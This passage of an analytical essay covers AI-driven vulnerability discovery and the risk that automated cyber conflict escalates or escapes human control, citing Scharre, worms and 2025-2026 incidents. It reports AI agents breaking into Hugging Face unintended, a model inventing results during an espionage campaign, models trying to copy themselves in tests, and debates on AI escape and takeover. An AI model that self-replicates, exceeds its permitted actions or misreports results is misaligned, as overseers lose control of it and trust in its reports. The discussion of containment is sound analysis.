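Brumley and Walker agreed that attackers would use automated tools too, since finding a flaw is the same task whether you then exploit it or patch it. They still expected defenders to gain more from easier searching, because defenders have to close every way in, while attackers need only one. Defenders can also check their code before anyone else sees it. Walker hoped for "investment parity", in which the side that invests best wins, but did not promise that defence would take the lead. He noted that the world spends far more on security than on malware.

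Mozilla's experience fits this forecast well. Mozilla controls its own code, employs people who can judge a bug report and can send updates directly to users. The AI Cyber Challenge also suggests that writing a patch can be quick. Its systems took 45 minutes on average, according to DARPA, whereas in 2016 DARPA cited estimates that finding and patching a flaw typically took ten months. But the 45 minutes did not include persuading the software's maintainers to accept a patch or getting users to install it.

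Those steps have become the bottleneck. Anthropic gave Mythos to selected companies and organisations through Project Glasswing, and in May 2026 it said that the first 50 had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. By September, according to the security researcher Patrick Garrity, only 10 per cent of the flaws found had been disclosed and less than 1 per cent fixed. His percentages probably describe a different set of flaws, since Mozilla's 271 repairs alone come to more than 2 per cent of 10,000. The backlog is still very large, which the journalist Jai Vijayan attributes to people doing most of the confirming and repairing.

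Garrity also found that Mythos rated about 90 per cent of its bugs as highly severe, while the software's maintainers gave that rating to about 60 per cent. Inflated ratings make it harder for maintainers to decide what to fix first. In October 2026 Anthropic began offering free scans to open-source projects. No person reviews the scan reports before they go out. The company says the quality of its reports has improved greatly since the start of the year. But even accurate reports add work for maintainers who are already behind.

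A patch can also help attackers. Cha and colleagues describe earlier research by Brumley in which a program used a patch to locate the flaw it repaired and then found a way to trigger that flaw. This puts anyone who has not installed the patch in more danger than before. Brumley told Scharre that his team had examined 4,000 commercially available internet routers and had yet to find a secure one. For owners of such devices, whether they receive a repair matters much more than how well the maker can find flaws.

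Defenders' best advantage in 2026 was early access to the strongest models, but it was insecure and temporary. Unauthorised users reportedly reached Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. In June Anthropic released a public version, Claude Fable 5, which passed requests about cybersecurity to a less capable model. An independent test found that all eight openly available models tested could identify one of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had publicised, including a small model that cost 11 cents per million tokens (the word fragments that models process). This does not make the small models equal to Mythos, because recognising a flaw that someone has already found is easier than discovering it.

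Brumley and Walker were therefore right about the technology but too optimistic about what defenders would do with it. Automation has made flaws much easier to find, and well-staffed organisations such as Mozilla have used it to repair their software quickly. Elsewhere, attackers can use a flaw as soon as they find it, while defenders still have to confirm it, fix it and distribute the repair. Brumley hoped, more modestly, to keep serious hacking out of the hands of the "average Joe", even if rich states could still do it. Cheap open models make that harder, unless the owners of ordinary software can patch it about as fast as those models improve.

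## Could automated cyber conflict escalate or spread beyond human control?

Programs that attack without human help could cause harm that nobody intended. Two states' systems might keep responding to each other's attacks until a minor incident became a major one. Scharre calls this a "flash cyberwar." He treats runaway malware as a separate danger, in which a single piece of malware might spread further than its makers wanted and survive attempts to remove it.

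### The argument for a flash cyberwar

Scharre expects competition over speed to push militaries, like stock-trading firms, into handing decisions to software. He thinks a physical war is unlikely to spiral out of control in seconds, because people can use a missile's flight time to see what is going wrong, whereas cyberattacks don't give them that time.

Scharre's main concern is automated hacking back, in which a system would both decide whether to counterattack and carry out the attack. The system might hit hijacked computers in a third country, and that country might then respond. By contrast, when the FBI took down the Coreflood botnet, a network of hijacked computers, automation only carried out a decision that people had made. The FBI's servers automatically told the infected machines to stop.

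Such an exchange could also spread beyond cyberspace, as in the case Robert Work imagined, where an automatic counterattack crashes an aeroplane. A government whose citizens had died might not believe the crash was an accident, or might not care. Scharre compares this with Pearl Harbor, and finds it hard to imagine that the United States would have stayed out of the war if Japan had blamed the attack on a rogue admiral.

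Finally, nobody could halt an automated cyber conflict the way an exchange can halt trading. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 10 per cent in minutes. Traders were already nervous when one company's program began selling 75,000 futures contracts at a pace set by trading volume, with no limit on price or time. High-frequency traders bought the contracts and resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. The fall ended when an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds. Regulators and exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades. In war, no one has the authority to stop both sides or reverse the damage. CNAS's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018) also draws this contrast.

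### What makes a spiral grow

Scharre's book has a simpler example, in which two Amazon sellers let programs set their prices for the same biology book. Once a day, one program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, to undercut it slightly. A few hours later the other set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. The second seller probably did not own the book and would have had to buy a copy to fill an order. Each full round multiplied the price by:

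0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

From an assumed starting price of $100, the price passes $23 million after about 52 rounds. At one round a day, that takes 52 days, which is long enough for someone to notice. The real price peaked at $23,698,655.93 before one of the sellers apparently noticed, then fell to $134.97. At one round every 10 milliseconds, the same rise would take about half a second.

The price rose because each round of repricing multiplied it by more than one. Speed determined only how long people had to intervene. If the second seller had charged 1.001 times the first seller's price, each round would have multiplied the price by about 0.9993, and the price would have fallen however fast the sellers repriced. Likewise, automated hacking back would cause a flash cyberwar only if each attack tended to provoke more or worse attacks in return. An article in War on the Rocks similarly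 sorts influences on cyber escalation into amplifiers and dampeners.

### The record of restraint

So far, the factors that dampen escalation have been stronger than those that drive it. In the Cato Institute paper *The Myth of the Cyber Offense*, Valeriano and Jensen (2019) examined 272 documented cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016. Only 89, about 33 per cent, drew a cyber response within a year. Of those responses, 54 were low-level, such as defacing a website, and states rarely responded with something more severe than the original attack. If each response had the same 33 per cent chance of drawing another, exchanges would average about 1.5 operations.

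Valeriano and Jensen also found that states use cyber operations as a substitute for force. After Turkey shot down a Russian warplane, for example, floods of junk traffic hit Turkish banks and government websites, which was much less dangerous than a missile strike. The figures leave out operations that stayed secret. Valeriano and Jensen also warned that a more aggressive American policy, adopted in 2018, could change the pattern.

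In a 2019 article summarised by the Saltzman Institute, Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan attributed the restraint to the nature of cyber weapons. A state may have no suitable weapon ready when it wants to retaliate, because breaking into a well-defended network can take months or years. The effects of cyber weapons are uncertain and often small. Using one may reveal it to the enemy or cause spies to lose their access. A cyberattack also seldom does enough damage to justify a military response.

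Public opinion may also limit escalation. In a survey experiment published in 2019, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found that Americans were less willing to escalate after a cyberattack than after a conventional or nuclear attack with the same effects.

This research is a good reason to be wary of Scharre's comparison with stock markets. A speaker in Texas National Security Review's *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (2026) complained that analogies with Pearl Harbor and 9/11 had made people focus on unlikely worst cases. Scharre's analogy has a similar weakness, because traders expect to profit from each trade, whereas a state often gains little by responding to a cyberattack.

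### Whether automation would change the record

But the record comes from operations run at human speed. A government that takes weeks to choose a response can check who attacked it, impose sanctions instead or do nothing. A system built to respond to every attack would raise the response rate from 33 per cent towards 100 per cent. If each counterattack also hit hijacked computers in two countries with similar systems, it could provoke two more counterattacks. The number of attacks would then double each round, even if none was severe. The reluctance that Kreps and Schneider measured would have no effect unless someone had programmed the system to show similar restraint.

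Automation also weakens the argument from long preparation. Just Security notes that a shortage of skilled operators often limits operations today, and predicts that autonomous agents will attack at a scale and speed people cannot match. Sulmeyer's *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (2026) lists the shortage of experts among the reasons cyberattacks have rarely had strategic effects, along with attackers' difficulty in predicting what an operation will do. AI agents can supply expert labour, but they cannot easily replace the kind of tests on real equipment that Stuxnet apparently needed. A very fast exchange would therefore probably consist of many crude attacks rather than sophisticated ones like Stuxnet.

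The record also lacks severe crises. According to the Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?*, there was no experience as of 2022 of cyber operations in a military crisis between nuclear-armed peers. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) argues that cyber operations that release tension in calm times may increase it when war already seems close.

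Buchanan and Cunningham (2020) studied this risk in a possible crisis between the United States and China. Hackers have to break into military networks well before they can attack them, and a state that discovers them may not know whether they are spying or about to attack. Long preparation can therefore cause escalation as well as slow it.

The evidence of restraint is strong for operations that people control and much weaker for automated ones. Scharre's view that escalation is a "real possibility" is reasonable if at least two rivals connect attack detection directly to counterattack, keep usable exploits ready and set no limit on the response. He explains well why people could not stop such an exchange, but says much less about why it would keep growing.

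### MonsterMind

Scharre wrote in 2018 that automated hacking back was "a theoretical concept" with no publicly known examples, though secrecy made it hard to be certain. But in a *Wired* interview published in August 2014, Edward Snowden, the former contractor who leaked documents from the National Security Agency (NSA), had described an NSA programme called MonsterMind. The programme, then in development, would detect the start of a foreign cyberattack, block it and automatically fire back. Snowden objected that attackers can disguise their location. Someone in China could make an attack appear to come from Russia, for example, and the United States might then hit a Russian hospital.

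Scharre should have mentioned Snowden's claim. If Snowden was right, a government was working on automated hacking back four years before the book came out, and "theoretical" understates how close the idea was to use. The claim does not contradict Scharre's statement, because Snowden described a planned system and not a counterattack that had taken place. It also rests on Snowden's word, since the NSA did not confirm it.

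### Malware that escapes its makers

Malware can get out of control even without an opponent. The Internet Worm of 1988 was meant only to spread, but it put so many copies of itself on the same machines that they became unusable. Contrary to Scharre's account, the worm had a safeguard against this. Its author, Robert Morris, made it check whether a computer already had a copy. He worried that administrators would fake a "yes", so he had the worm install itself anyway every seventh time it got that answer. According to the appeals court that upheld his conviction, he underestimated how often the worm would make this check.

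The 2008 worm Conficker was harder to stop because its makers kept improving it. Each day it generated hundreds of new internet addresses, only one of which led to its makers and their updates, so defenders could not block a fixed list. The makers released as many as five versions, often within weeks of a new countermeasure, and at one point the worm infected an estimated 8 to 15 million computers. A group of industry experts eventually contained it. Scharre thinks they succeeded because people had to write each update, which kept the contest at human speed.

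NotPetya did far more damage. Russian military intelligence released it in June 2017 through an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It spread by itself through company networks and made data unrecoverable at firms such as the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck. It even reached companies in Russia. The White House estimated the total damage at about $10 billion. Western governments publicly blamed Russia, imposed sanctions and brought criminal charges, but did not use force. NotPetya is evidence that simple automation can cause enormous unintended harm without leading to war.

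Scharre worries more about adaptive malware, which would rewrite itself to survive countermeasures without its makers having to update it. That would remove the delay that helped defenders against Conficker. Brumley told him that someone could create "this kind of ultimate malware", and that it might get out of control and be "a really big pain for a while". This describes a temporary loss of control, and it assumes that defenders would catch up.

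An early form of adaptive malware has since appeared. In November 2025 Google described PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program designed to use Google's Gemini model to rewrite the program's code so that antivirus software would not recognise it. Google judged that the program could not yet break into a victim's network. PROMPTFLUX also depended on access to Gemini, which Google could cut off.

### AI agents in real attacks

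The same month, Anthropic reported that Chinese hackers had used its programming tool, Claude Code, against about 30 companies and government agencies. CNAS's *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts with Knowing They’re Happening* (2026) calls this the first known large-scale cyber campaign with minimal human involvement. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, but people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded, and the AI sometimes invented results.

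This campaign had much of the autonomy Scharre expected, but it was not runaway malware. The attackers wanted information, and because the model ran on Anthropic's computers, the company could detect the activity and ban the accounts. CNAS points out that most attacks using AI will be less visible and that the US government has no systematic way to identify them.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the machine-learning company Hugging Face. According to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict*, Hugging Face detected them almost at once with the help of its own AI agents. The break-in was closer to a loss of control than the 2025 campaign, because nobody at OpenAI had intended to attack an outside company. The quick detection suggests that defenders can also work at machine speed, at least when they have good tools.

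Human attackers have meanwhile found more uses for AI. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in July, in *AI can now power every stage of a cyberattack*, that researchers had found attackers using it to identify security flaws, generate commands and carry out parts of intrusions. None of these uses involves malware escaping its makers' control or states retaliating automatically.

### Scharre's later views

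In October 2025, just before Anthropic's report, Scharre discussed these dangers again in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation that produces a podcast. He thought fully automated physical warfare might be 30 or 40 years away, but expected attackers and defenders in cyberspace to have to "cede control to machines" much sooner. He acknowledged that there were no real historical examples of accidental wars, and thought an incident between autonomous systems would probably not cause a full-scale war unless leaders were looking for an excuse.

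Adaptive malware still worried Scharre most. He said that programs could already copy themselves and take over computing resources, and that AI models had occasionally tried to copy themselves in tests. The models were not yet skilled enough at software engineering for this, but he was sure they would improve. They did so quickly, as Claude Mythos's exploits showed six months later. Scharre also suggested that attackers might benefit more than defenders because they accept more risk. A company may hesitate to let an AI defend its network if the AI might treat employees as the weak point and lock them out.

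He proposed a human circuit breaker as a remedy, including for autonomous cyber weapons. A system would stop itself at a set limit and continue only if a person restarted it. This is better than the human supervision he had called an "illusion of safety" in 2018, because it does not depend on a person to stop the system. It could also work without the enemy's agreement. If either bookseller's program had stopped at $200, the other would have had nothing to react to and the spiral would have ended. But a military that stops counterattacking has no guarantee that its enemy will stop too, so such a limit is hardest to accept during an escalating conflict, when it is most needed.

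In March 2026, Scharre (2026) urged the Pentagon to adopt military AI faster, but warned that the processes for ensuring its reliability would have to catch up. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reported modest progress on nuclear escalation, the most dangerous kind, noting that China had publicly agreed with the United States in November 2024 that people must keep control of nuclear weapons. No comparable agreement covers automated cyberattacks.

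### Can ordinary security contain the danger?

Several security specialists think fears of uncontrollable AI hacking are exaggerated. Johnson (2026), in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, quotes Matt Hartman, a former American cybersecurity official, who recommends monitoring AI agents, restricting their actions and detecting unusual behaviour. Hartman accepts that these controls somewhat reduce the agents' capability and speed. A company may be able to tolerate that, but it is harder to accept for a military in the kind of race Scharre describes.

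Matt Tait, formerly of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, argues that there is "zero chance" of Anthropic's best models escaping and running elsewhere, because they need what are in effect supercomputers. Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, rejected a warning by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI agents might take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He said Amodei had not explained how the agents would break in, survive or evade the police.

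Martin's objection is strong against predictions of total takeover. Tait's objection holds for the largest models, but adaptive malware would not need one. A smaller model that runs on ordinary computers might be enough to help a worm keep evading defenders, and Conficker and NotPetya caused serious problems without any AI.

Malware that depends on a company's model is easier to stop, because the company can cut off its access. Governments can also intervene, and Csernatoni and Pawlak describe a 2026 US order that barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, which in effect disabled them for every customer. Cutting off access is the closest equivalent in cyberspace to a stock exchange halting trading, but it cannot stop an open model running on an attacker's own machines.
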